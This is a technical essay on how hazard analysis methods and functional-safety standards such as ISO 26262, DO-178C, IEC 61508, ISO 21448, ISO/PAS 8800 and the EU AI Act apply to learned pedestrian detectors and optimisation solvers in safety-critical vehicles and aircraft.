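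Sun, Li and Zio (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, compared the four methods for an automatic emergency braking system. (FRAM examines how normal variations in a system's functions can combine.) They judged the methods using a theory of why people accept and use new technology. This is a sensible way to find out which method engineers would adopt, but an easy method can still miss hazards. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compared STPA with functional hazard analysis, which examines what happens when each of a system's functions goes wrong. It concluded that STPA was the better choice for producing safety requirements for interacting, software-intensive systems.

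Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) also compared FMEA and STPA in a case study. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, a Finnish review for the nuclear industry, compares fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and STPA. Such comparisons can show that one method finds hazards another misses, but they cannot directly measure how many hazards all the methods miss.

Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and their solution gives a rough answer here. Suppose one team finds $n_1$ hazards, another team finds $n_2$ without seeing the first team's list, and $m$ appear on both lists. If the two searches are independent and every hazard is equally easy to find, the estimated total is

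$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

If one team lists 40 hazards, the other lists 50, and 25 are on both lists, the teams have found 65 between them. The estimated total is 80, so about 15 are still missing. Real searches break both assumptions. Hazards that are obvious to one team are usually obvious to the other, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If there were twenty more hazards that neither team could have imagined, the three counts would be the same, and so would the estimate.

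The estimate is still useful as a lower limit, and it takes little extra effort when several people already work separately. The contributors to CV-HAZOP worked separately before comparing their results, with at least three people on each part of the model. Their list also grew beyond 947 entries, and *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* reports more than 1,000.

A more direct test would give analysts the design of a system that later failed, without telling them about the failure. The test could use the description of Uber's software as it was before the Tempe crash, provided the analysts did not recognise it. The share of teams that identified discarding an object's earlier positions as a hazard would measure how well a method finds hazards of that kind. Repeating the test with MISO's state estimator would measure how well it finds a solver hazard.

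## What do safety standards written for conventional software require, and where do they fall short?

IEC 61508 is the general safety standard, from which many industries have derived their own. ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. DO-178C, which has a separate origin, is the usual basis for approving aircraft software. All three rely on a hazard analysis to identify the functions that could cause harm. The hazard determines the integrity level for each function, and that level determines how strictly developers must specify, build and check the software.

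*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes the principle behind ISO 26262: if developers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failure will be acceptable. The standard does not focus on measuring how often the software is wrong. This makes sense for conventional software, because specification, review and testing remove faults, and nobody can reliably estimate how many are left. But a team can train a pedestrian detector rigorously and still produce one that misses 3 percent of people.

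### From hazard to integrity level

ISO 26262 rates each hazardous event for severity ($S$, from 1 to 3), for exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the event could do harm ($E$, from 1 to 4), and for controllability ($C$, from 1 if nearly every driver could avoid the harm to 3 if few could). The standard gives the resulting level in a table, which amounts to adding up the ratings:

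$$S+E+C = 10 \to \text{ASIL D},\quad 9 \to \text{C},\quad 8 \to \text{B},\quad 7 \to \text{A}.$$

Lower totals require only ordinary quality management (QM). For a driverless car in a city, "fails to brake for a pedestrian" scores 3 + 4 + 3, so it is ASIL D. If a driver is supervising and could nearly always brake in time, $C$ falls to 1 and the level drops to ASIL B. The detector is the same in both cars, so the lower level depends on a claim about the driver. Such a claim can fail, as it did in Tempe, where Uber's operator was watching her phone.

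DO-178C bases the level on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. Each level has a number of objectives, such as showing that the code complies with its requirements:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every statement, decision and condition |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
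| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of the code |

Medical device software follows IEC 62304, which has three classes based on how serious an injury could be. It prescribes a development process but largely lets the manufacturer choose the coding and testing techniques. Railways in Europe use EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 (CENELEC, *NEK EN 50716:2023*, 2023). Like IEC 61508, it has safety integrity levels (SILs) and tables of recommended techniques, but one of its tables also has an entry for machine learning.

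### Traceable requirements

DO-178C requires documented links, in both directions, from each system requirement through more detailed software requirements to the code. Reviewers can use these links to find required functions that are missing and code that no requirement calls for.

For the detector, engineers can link "report every pedestrian within 60 metres" to the training data and to the program that runs the network, but not to the parameters that determine what the network classifies as a pedestrian. CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment to EN 50716 from April 2026, describes the same gap. DO-178C requires developers to show that data files that change a program's behaviour are correct and complete. They can do this for a file that lists the maximum speed for each flap setting, but not for a network's parameters, because no requirement specifies the correct value of each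 one.

Partial requirements are still possible. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) suggests rules such as "a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall". Such a rule can remove false alarms but can't find a person the detector has missed.

The planner does much better here. The constraint $2 - d(x) \le 0$ corresponds directly to the requirement "keep two metres from pedestrians". If a similar requirement for cyclists has no matching constraint, the documents show the missing link. But if nobody wrote a requirement for cyclists, the documents show no missing link, even though the car can still hit a cyclist.

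### Readable design and code review

ISO 26262 calls for small components with simple interfaces, and its coding rules restrict recursion, hidden data flow and memory allocation at run time. The code that runs a neural network can follow all these rules because it is mostly short loops. A reviewer could approve every line of a pedestrian detector's code without learning whether the detector recognises people in dark clothing.

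Salay and Czarnecki point out that reviewing a pedestrian detector's logic would be useful even without a specification, since any reviewer knows what a pedestrian looks like. However, nobody can read that logic. Salay and colleagues also advise against using one network for everything from camera image to steering command, because such a design has no stable parts to examine separately.

Solver code is readable, but there may be too much of it to review. A small custom solver can use a fixed amount of memory and be short enough to review thoroughly. One person reading 150 lines an hour would need roughly four years to read SCIP's million lines, and new releases would appear in the meantime. For third-party software, IEC 62304 requires manufacturers of higher-risk devices to check the supplier's published list of known bugs for any that could create a hazard. This check would cover the fixes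 listed in SCIP's release notes, but not unreported bugs.

### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Under DO-178C, engineers derive the tests from the requirements, then use coverage to find code those tests missed. The Level A criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can independently change the decision's outcome.

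Suppose a conventional program brakes a car if a person is near *and* in the lane. Three tests satisfy MC/DC: near and in the lane, near but outside it, and in the lane but far away. If the programmer typed "or" by mistake, the car brakes in the second and third tests, which exposes the error. In a program like this, each rule is a visible branch, so an untested rule appears as a gap in coverage.

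A simple neural network has no such branches. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero if it isn't:

```
for each layer:
    for each unit in the layer:
        total = bias[unit]
        for each input:
            total = total + weight[unit, input] * value[input]
        if total > 0:
            output[unit] = total
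        else:
            output[unit] = 0
```

Apart from the loops, the program contains one decision with a single condition. If two units have weights of 1 and −1 and no bias, an input of 1 gives them totals of 1 and −1, so this one input executes every line and produces both outcomes of the decision. Almost any image does the same in a large network, so one photograph of a brick wall could give a pedestrian detector full Level A coverage.

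DO-178C requires tests to come from the requirements, so the brick wall could not be the only test. But coverage could no longer reveal what the other tests had missed, because it measures only the code, and the network's distinctions between people and backgrounds are in its parameters. A network with 1,000 units can produce up to $2^{1000}$ patterns of positive and zero outputs, all through the same "if". Retraining could change the output on every image without changing a line of this program. CENELEC's draft warns that nobody can know what coverage testing achieves on trained software. Code coverage is easy to measure, though nearly meaningless for such software, but the warning is true of coverage of the situations the software will meet.

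Solver code has more branches, but it has a similar problem. For example, Newton's method for $x^3 - 2x + 2 = 0$ can be coded as a loop that returns "converged" when the error is small enough and "limit reached" after 50 rounds. A starting guess of −2 converges quickly, while a guess of 0 never converges and reaches the limit. Those two tests execute every line and both outcomes of every decision, but they don't show that a guess of 0.5 converges or that a guess of 0.1 never does.

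A team can cover the planner's solver in much the same way, using an easy problem, a contradictory one, one that exceeds the limit on rounds, one with badly scaled numbers, and a few more for internal branches. These tests are worth running because they check how the car responds to each kind of answer. Coverage is more useful for a solver than for a network because it can also show that tests never reached a rarely used repair routine, but it can't show how often the solver will run out of time in traffic.

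### Execution time

DO-178C requires developers to examine a program's worst-case execution time. A frozen network does nearly the same arithmetic on every image, so its execution time is easier to bound than that of many conventional programs. The time taken by later steps, such as removing duplicate detections in a crowded scene, can vary more, as can the time taken to access shared memory.

A solver has no natural limit on its number of rounds, so designers impose one. If each round takes at most 3 milliseconds and the limit is 25 rounds, the solver stops within 75 milliseconds, inside the planner's 100-millisecond cycle. But if the solver needs 30 rounds, it returns "time limit" after the 25th, and the car has no finished plan even though the software met its deadline. A requirement for a usable plan within 100 milliseconds would expose this problem, but to show that the software meets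 it, engineers need a proven bound on the number of rounds required, which exists only for some classes of problem.

### Controlled change

All three standards require developers to work out which parts a change affects and retest them. For a retrained detector, that means testing everything again. To reproduce an approved detector, a team must keep its training images, labels, settings and software versions as well as the program.

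When engineers add a constraint to a planner, they can trace it to a requirement and test it, but they should also check whether it leaves the planner with no feasible solution in more situations. They should repeat all the tests when they adopt a new version of the solver.

### How much of ISO 26262 still applies

Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in the first edition of ISO 26262, 34 of which apply to individual components. They sorted these 34 by whether a developer could use them on a learned component:

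- Some work unchanged, such as testing boundary values, or injecting faults by breaking connections in the network.
- Others need adapting. Reviewers can't walk through a network's logic as they would a program's.
- About 40 percent don't apply at all, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes.

Many of the techniques that the standard highly recommends still work, but most of these are for the lower ASILs. Fewer are for ASIL D, where developers most need them.

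In the 2018 follow-up, Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods and asked what happens if a component has no specification or if nobody can interpret it. For each ASIL $a$, they calculated

$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)},$$

where $C(m)$ is 1 if method $m$ is still usable and 0 if not, and $R(m,a)$ is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. The averages over the four ASILs were:

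| Component | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but interpretable | 50% | 52% |
| Has a specification, but not interpretable | 26% | 97% |

By this measure, engineers can use at most 26 percent of the verification methods and 52 percent of the testing methods on a pedestrian detector, because it has neither a full specification nor interpretable logic. They could use nearly all of the methods on a planner's solver, which has an exact mathematical specification and readable code, but the solver can still run out of time or lack a constraint for cyclists. The scores measure only whether engineers can carry out the methods, so a high score doesn't mean the methods would find the hazards.

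Salay and colleagues propose stating requirements by their purpose. For example, the standard could require accepted techniques for making the implementation clearer, instead of banning the reuse of variable names. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes a larger change, replacing fixed lists of measures for each integrity level with a structured argument that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient. This is more flexible, but assessors have less of an agreed list to help them judge the argument.

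### Does IEC 61508 rule out AI?

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in its table of software architecture techniques and marks it as not recommended from SIL 2 to SIL 4. *AI at work* (2021) notes that at SIL 1 it is "neither recommended nor not recommended". A developer can still use a technique marked as not recommended, but has to justify it and get the assessor's agreement.

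*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (2022) interprets the entry as covering AI in general, because AI may make software harder to understand, predict and test. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue that the entry covers only AI that reacts to faults in the control system, because such reactions would make the system unpredictable, and not AI that performs the system's normal function.

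The narrower reading fits the text better. The standard's description of the technique refers to rules derived directly from the specification and checked against it, which suggests earlier rule-based expert systems. Developers do not derive a pedestrian detector's parameters this way. But the narrower reading gives them little help, because they must still meet the standard's other requirements.

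Dynamic reconfiguration, the next row of the table, is also not recommended from SIL 2 upwards. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) treats repeated learning as a form of it. That objection applies to a model that keeps learning in service, but not to one with frozen parameters. An assessor might also raise it against an optimiser that redistributes braking among the other three wheels when one brake fails.

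The third edition will not settle much of this. According to IEC (2025), the only requirements on AI in the draft of the software part are references to outside guidance. The draft scope of Part 1, published by BSI, covers one class of AI technology directly and a second only in combination with a newer standard written for AI. Other changes, including requirements on regression testing and a new annex on software tools, would affect both learned models and solvers. IEC (2026) still lists the edition as in development, with voting on the final text due to close on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, and the 2010 edition applies until the new one is published.

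The European rail standard addresses machine learning more directly. *AI in railway software*, published by Critical Software, a company that sells engineering services, interprets a table in the standard as prohibiting machine learning in the software architecture at any safety integrity level (SIL). The draft amendment to the standard would leave the technical requirements unchanged but clarify that the table does not directly apply to tools, so a developer could use a language model to draft test cases for a signalling system without breaching the table's entry on machine learning.

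### Solvers as tools and as flight software

Aviation rules treat a solver differently depending on when it runs. A solver that engineers use on the ground is a tool, and the supplement DO-330 explains how to qualify one, meaning how to show that it is trustworthy enough for its role. DO-178C assigns a tool qualification level from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. For Level A software, the possibilities are:

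| Use of the solver | Possible harm from an error | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Computes a table of advisories that the aircraft will carry | Puts a wrong entry into the flight software | TQL-1 |
| Proves a property, and engineers also omit a different check because of the proof | Hides an error | TQL-4 |
| Proves a property, replacing only the check it automates | Hides an error | TQL-5 |
| Computes commands in flight | Sends a wrong command, or none | Not a tool: it must meet Level A itself |

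TQL-1 is roughly as demanding as Level A, and a large general-purpose solver would struggle to meet it. But a tool needs qualification only if engineers rely on its output without verifying it. For a collision-avoidance table computed by dynamic programming, a simpler program could check that each entry follows from the entries it depends on. The team would then have to qualify that program instead of the solver. Neither program would detect an error in the model of how aircraft move.

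A code generator such as CVXGEN is a tool, and the solver it writes is flight software. If engineers verify the generated code as thoroughly as handwritten code, they don't have to qualify the generator.

Software that trains a network is also a tool whose output becomes part of the product, so the same rule would make it TQL-1 at Level A unless engineers verify the parameters. They can't do this directly, because there are no correct parameters to compare with. A program that converts a finished network to 8-bit numbers is easier to check, since engineers can run the original and converted networks on the same images. That comparison would have caught the failure of the cucumber detector, which found no cucumbers after conversion.

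Another supplement, DO-333, allows mathematical proof to replace some reviews and tests. The notation must have an exact meaning, engineers must justify every assumption, and the method must be sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. Engineers who replace tests with proof can also replace structural coverage with other evidence, including evidence that the set of requirements is complete and that the code contains no unintended data flow. They must still run some tests on the real flight computer.

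For an embedded solver, a proof could be much more informative than testing every branch of its code. It could establish that the solver reaches an answer within 25 rounds for every problem in a stated class. If the proof assumes exact arithmetic, the team must show that rounding on the flight computer doesn't invalidate it. If an SMT solver produced the proof, a false "unsatisfiable" result could make it worthless, so the team would have to qualify the SMT solver or check its proof with a smaller program.

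DO-333 helps less with the detector, because there is no full specification to prove the detector against. The standard is easier to apply to networks with a few meaningful inputs, such as those that imitate a collision-avoidance table.

### When a low integrity level is enough

Existing standards are arguably good enough, because they assign integrity levels to functions, whatever the technology. If something else would prevent the harm, engineers can develop the learned or solver-based component to a lower level. ISO 26262 allows a team to split an ASIL D requirement between a component developed to ASIL D and another developed under QM, if the two are sufficiently independent. IEC 62304 allows a manufacturer to put software in a lower class if measures outside the software control the risk. Braband and Schäbe expect that an assistance system will normally need no SIL if a human can always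 override it.

This approach works well for catching a solver's wrong answers. A short conventional program can calculate where a plan would take the car and reject any plan that passes within two metres of a reported pedestrian. Engineers can specify, review and test that program to ASIL D, and leave the solver at QM even if it has bugs. The solver must not be able to overwrite the checker's memory or use up its processor time, and the car needs a safe response when the checker rejects a plan.

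A checker works much less well for pedestrians the detector misses. The standard gives a QM component no credit for preventing harm, so the checker has to achieve ASIL D alone. A program that could confirm to ASIL D that nobody was missing from the detector's list would itself be an ASIL D pedestrian detector, and the car could use it instead. It is easier to check whether radar or lidar shows anything solid in the car's path, without identifying it. This would catch many missed pedestrians, but it could also make the car brake for harmless debris.

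A person can serve as the check only if they have enough time and attention. Staff can study a radiotherapy plan before treatment begins, but a driver who has watched a car brake correctly for months may have two seconds to notice that it isn't braking.

Assigning a low level without any such protection does not make the function safer. A low level suits a detector that only triggers a parking chime, because its errors do little harm. Even SIL 1 is demanding for emergency braking in a driverless car, because the detector in the earlier example that always missed one person in 1,000 would exceed the SIL 1 ceiling by a factor of 200.

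Braband and Schäbe propose counting such errors against the failure rate that the standard allows for random faults. If the detector received half of the SIL 1 allowance, or $5\times10^{-6}$ per hour, it could miss at most one person in 400,000, assuming two critical encounters an hour as before. This gives developers a target they can test against, unlike ISO 26262's lists of methods. But the method works only if the errors are statistically predictable, and a test result from before electric scooters appeared is weak evidence of the error rate afterwards.

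## What do the newer AI safety standards add, and do they cover solvers?

Braband and Schäbe would treat a detector's misses like random hardware failures. Newer standards put such misses in a separate category, harm that occurs without a malfunction. This category also matters for solvers, because a planner with no constraint for cyclists has not malfunctioned when its vehicle hits one. However, most of the newer documents were written with learned models in mind.

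### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 deals with hazards that malfunctions cause. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that functional insufficiencies cause in road vehicles, and calls its subject the safety of the intended functionality. An insufficiency can lie in the specification or in performance, and it does no harm until a triggering condition occurs:

| Triggering condition | Insufficiency | Kind |
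|---|---|---|
| A parked car hides a pedestrian's legs | The detector often misses people it sees only from the waist up | Performance |
| Someone pushes a bicycle across the road | The designers assumed that bicycles travel along lanes | Specification |
| Someone steps out less than two metres from the car's path | The planner has no plan for braking when it cannot keep two metres | Specification |
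| Several people cross at once | The solver needs more rounds than it has time for | Performance |

The last two rows concern the solver, and the standard's concepts fit it without any adjustment.

Developers can respond by changing the design, for example by making the car slow down beside parked cars. They can also restrict the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the car is designed to operate in. Both work only for known triggering conditions, so ISO 21448 also requires a search for unknown ones. No search can show that none remain, so the manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum collision rate, and a validation target, such as the hours of collision-free driving that would be enough evidence that the car meets the criterion. The standard does not specify these numbers.

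### From a hazard to a data requirement

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in vehicles. Engineers analyse hazards under those two standards, then apply ISO/PAS 8800 once they have assigned a safety requirement to an AI component. Its main addition is a separate engineering process for datasets, which covers safety analysis, requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance.

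Suppose the hazard is that the car doesn't brake for someone who walks out from behind a parked car. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles gives an indicative limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation. The other numbers here are made up. The team allots a tenth of that limit to this hazard. It assumes that such an encounter happens once in 1,000 hours, that the radar misses one of these people in ten, and that one collision in ten is fatal. The detector may then miss at most this share of them:

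$$\frac{10^{-8}}{10^{-3}\times 0.1\times 0.1} = 10^{-3}.$$

Following the order of work in ISO/PAS 8800, the team might continue like this:

1. It writes a requirement for the detector: report anyone visible from the waist up by the time the car is 25 metres away, missing at most one in 1,000.
2. It analyses how the data could undermine this requirement. There may be too few such people in the images, annotators may skip half-hidden people, or the same person may appear in both the training and the test data.
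3. It turns each problem into a data requirement. Annotators must label anyone whose head and shoulders are visible, a second annotator must check, and the test images must come from other cities and show at least 3,000 different people with hidden legs.
4. It collects evidence, which includes records that the data meet these requirements and the test results for this group. If the detector misses none of the 3,000, the team can claim a miss rate of at most one in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence.
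5. It links all this in an assurance argument, the part of the safety case that explains why the evidence supports the requirement, and keeps checking the assumptions in service. If such encounters turn out to happen once in 100 hours, the permitted miss rate falls to one in 10,000.

The written labelling rule matters because people don't always label the same data the same way. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, their second labels matched their first only 81 percent of the time. Labelling half-hidden pedestrians probably involves at least as much judgement.

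The radar's miss rate is the least reliable number in the example. If whatever hides the person from the camera also hides them from the radar, the radar might miss nearly all of them. The detector's allowance would then shrink by a factor of ten, and the test set would need 30,000 people. Meeting the data requirements would not expose this mistake, because they are all derived from the assumed miss rate.

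### Classes of technology and levels of use

ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety functions in any industry. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged. It first asks what an AI technology is used for. If solvers count as AI, the levels of use could look like this:

| Level | Use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically | The detector that triggers braking |
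| A2 | In the safety system, but without making such decisions | A network that reports a dirty camera lens |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A solver that computes a collision-avoidance table |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot | A solver that checks a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A system that keeps longer gaps, so that emergency braking is needed less often |
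| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A music recommender |

It then sorts the technology into three classes. Class I technology can be developed and reviewed under existing safety standards. Class II technology can't fully meet them, but additional methods can make up the difference. Class III technology has no known set of methods that would be sufficient. One component can contain elements from several classes. For example, the software libraries that run a neural network may belong to Class I, while the deep-learning model itself is more likely to be in Class II or III.

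For Class II, developers list the properties they want at each of three stages: acquiring data, learning from them, and producing outputs. They then choose methods for achieving those properties and set criteria for accepting the results. For the detector, a property of the learning stage might be that the model detects people whose legs are hidden, and the criterion might be the miss rate of one in 1,000.

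The classification is less helpful on the developer's main question, which is whether adequate methods exist for the detector. The developer has to answer that question first to choose between Class II and Class III. The document does state plainly that it has no adequate methods to offer for Class III at levels A1 to C.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, is a technical specification, so it can contain requirements, whereas a technical report can only provide information. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 sets requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 gives examples. BSI says that AI and functional safety specialists are writing the series together. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 uses the same classes and relies on the new series for Class II.

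### Learning assurance in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in 2024 on "learning assurance", which is meant to give as much confidence in a trained model as DO-178C's traceable requirements give in conventional software.

Developers define the conditions in which the model will operate and show that the data represent them. They then train the model and check how well it performs on data it has not seen. After converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer, they verify it again. DO-178C can still apply to the code that runs the model, so learning assurance supplements it.

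In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI based on this work. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them in a team. SAE, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, have been writing a joint process standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. It sets out how to specify, train and verify a learned component before it passes to the established processes for software and hardware.

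Both efforts concern models that learn from data. A collision-avoidance table that a solver computed in advance therefore stays under DO-178C and its rules for tools. If engineers train a network to imitate the table, the network needs learning assurance as well, even though it may give nearly the same advice as the table.

### Methods based on a safety case

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case covering the whole product. It lists many topics for developers to address, including perception, machine learning, planning, control and timing, and lets them choose the technology. Koopman, who wrote the independent analysis of the Cruise collision, was the standard's principal author.

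Researchers at the University of York developed two methods for building such a case. SACE covers the whole autonomous system in eight stages, from defining its operating context to verifying the result. One stage covers keeping the system safe outside that context. AMLAS covers a learned component in six stages: its role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For the car, SACE would produce the requirement that the detector report people by 25 metres, and AMLAS would structure the evidence that it does.

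Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out that neither method gives detailed guidance on how to define requirements for a learned component, judge whether they are good enough, or show that they follow from the system's requirements, which leaves an important gap between the two. The criticism is more credible because Hawkins is also a lead author of both methods. They suggest writing partial requirements and using checks in operation to cover some of what those requirements miss.

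### Missing numbers

None of these documents states how often a pedestrian detector may miss someone. Two manufacturers could follow ISO/PAS 8800, choose limits that differ by a factor of 100, and each write an argument justifying its own limit. A regulator would have to judge both without an agreed figure for comparison.

ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for a particular project. Its introduction explains that uses of AI differ so widely, and the technology changes so fast, that ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptable. This is a good reason not to fix one miss rate for every detector. The permitted rate in the example depended on how often people step out from behind parked cars and on what the radar detects, and both differ from car to car.

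It is a weaker reason for having no number at all. The European regulation's limit of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour applies to the whole vehicle, so manufacturers can divide it differently without changing the total. The drafters could have required manufacturers to start from such a published figure and disclose how they divided it. An assessor could then dispute the assumption about radar instead of the whole conclusion.

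In the opinion piece *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (Embedded Computing Design, 2026), a safety engineer predicts that ISO 8800 will move certification towards evidence of how a system performs. He advises teams with vehicles due in 2027 and 2028 to plan for it now. If he is right, the lack of common targets will soon become a practical problem.

### Which documents reach solvers?

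None of these documents is law, but a regulator can give one legal force by citing it in a rule, and a carmaker can require its suppliers to follow one.

| Document | Status | Does its scope include solvers? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | Yes, when they are part of a driving function that depends on sensing |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | Only if they count as AI, and most of the detail is on learning |
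| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published January 2024, for information only | Probably, but mostly by referring them back to existing standards |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation | Only if they count as AI |
| EASA guidance and proposal | Guidance 2024, proposal November 2025 | No |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Still a draft when EASA made its proposal | No |
| UL 4600 | Third edition 2023 | Yes, through its requirements on planning and control |
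| SACE | Published | Yes, but not in detail for individual components |
| AMLAS | Published | No |

According to standards catalogues, ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), appeared on 8 January 2024, and the comment period on a committee draft of ISO/IEC TS 22440's third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. As a committee draft, Part 3 is still some way from publication.

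TR 5469 defines an AI model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of a system, process or data. This definition is broad enough to cover both the planner's equations for how the car moves and the stopping-distance formula $\theta_1 v + \theta_2 v^2$. The Bureau of Indian Standards' text adds that when engineers set a model's parameters by hand, as is often feasible for simple linear or logical models, existing standards can apply and the model belongs in Class I. A planner with handwritten constraints could therefore count as AI and still fall under IEC 61508, with no added requirements. The definition of Class II also leaves room to argue that the planner belongs there instead, because existing standards don't ensure that the solver finds a plan in time.

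ISO/PAS 8800 is not restricted to particular AI methods either, but it concentrates on machine learning. It has about 16 pages on datasets, a section on deriving requirements for supervised learning, and annexes on neural networks and machine-learning metrics. No heading mentions optimisation, constraints or convergence. If the team followed the pedestrian example for the planner, it would get as far as "return a plan within 100 milliseconds" and then reach a chapter about training data, which the planner doesn't have. The team could use recorded traffic situations as a test set, but that would be its own adaptation of the standard.

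The road-vehicle standards may not fully cover some solvers. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings. ISO says this excludes an engine control unit that uses AI to improve performance, but that ISO/PAS 8800 covers it. However, an engine controller based on model predictive control, like the one General Motors uses, may not count as AI. If it doesn't, only ISO 26262 applies, and that standard deals with malfunctions. If the controller correctly solves a badly written problem and the car surges forward, none of the three standards clearly treats this as a functional insufficiency.

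Guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC, 2022) shows how easily solvers are overlooked. It gives route planning in a self-driving car as an example of a computation, but defines "algorithm" as generally meaning something developed by machine learning. Route planners are often search programs that don't use machine learning.

### The European definition of AI

The EU's AI Act is binding, unlike the standards, so its definition of AI has legal consequences. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed "search and optimization methods" among the techniques that make software AI, which would have covered the planner. The final Act dropped the list and defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A planner that works out a braking command from a list of pedestrians arguably does this. But the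 Act's recitals exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, which could exclude the planner because people wrote its constraints.

The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July. The guidelines can be read either way on whether they cover solvers. One paragraph lists search and optimisation methods among the logic- and knowledge-based approaches that count as AI. Three paragraphs later, the guidelines exclude systems that improve, speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods", because such systems don't go beyond basic data processing. They also exclude classical heuristics, giving the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves.

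Read literally, the exclusion covers software that speeds up an optimiser but not the optimiser itself. It would be odd to treat an established method as AI but a neural network that imitates it as basic data processing, because the network is less predictable and can give inconsistent answers to the same problem. The exclusion requires such a model to maintain performance, so a developer might have to show that it does not give inconsistent answers before relying on the exclusion.

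In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues that a system's age should be irrelevant to whether it counts as basic data processing. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that long-established use can indicate that a system does only that. The ICCL also argues that the guidelines contradict the Act, under which learning, reasoning or modelling alone is enough to go beyond basic data processing. Both objections seem sound. The Commission notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

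The answer matters most for medical devices, such as an insulin pump that adjusts doses by model predictive control. If the pump's controller is an AI system and a safety component, and the law requires an outside body to assess the pump, the Act's requirements on risk management, records and human oversight apply. If the controller is not an AI system, only the medical device rules apply.

The Act applies to cars and aircraft indirectly. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes the rules for those sectors, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108* sets out for aviation. Amendments in July 2026 extended this duty to more of the aviation rules and moved machinery to a similar arrangement, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August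 2028.

The same amendments postponed the high-risk requirements. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, sets out the old and new dates:

| High-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, including some uses in critical infrastructure such as power grids | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

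FEDIL also lists cars and aircraft under the later date, but they will feel the requirements only through their own sector's rules.

The amendments also narrowed the term "safety component". Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system intended solely for "performance optimisation" does not fulfil a safety function. This depends on the system's purpose, not its mathematics, so a planner that minimises an objective to avoid pedestrians still has a safety function. A system that only saves fuel does not, but it is still a safety component if its failure would create a risk to health or safety, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

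### Do solvers need rules of their own?

Existing rules may well be enough for solvers. Most of the methods in ISO 26262 still work on a solver, and a short conventional program can check its plans. ISO 21448 already covers the driving function that the planner belongs to, including what happens when a plan is correct but unsafe. SCSC justifies its focus by arguing that AI and machine learning pose the greatest assurance challenges, which is a reasonable priority given limited expert time. A rule for "solvers" might also cover thousands of harmless programs that only fit a line through measurements.

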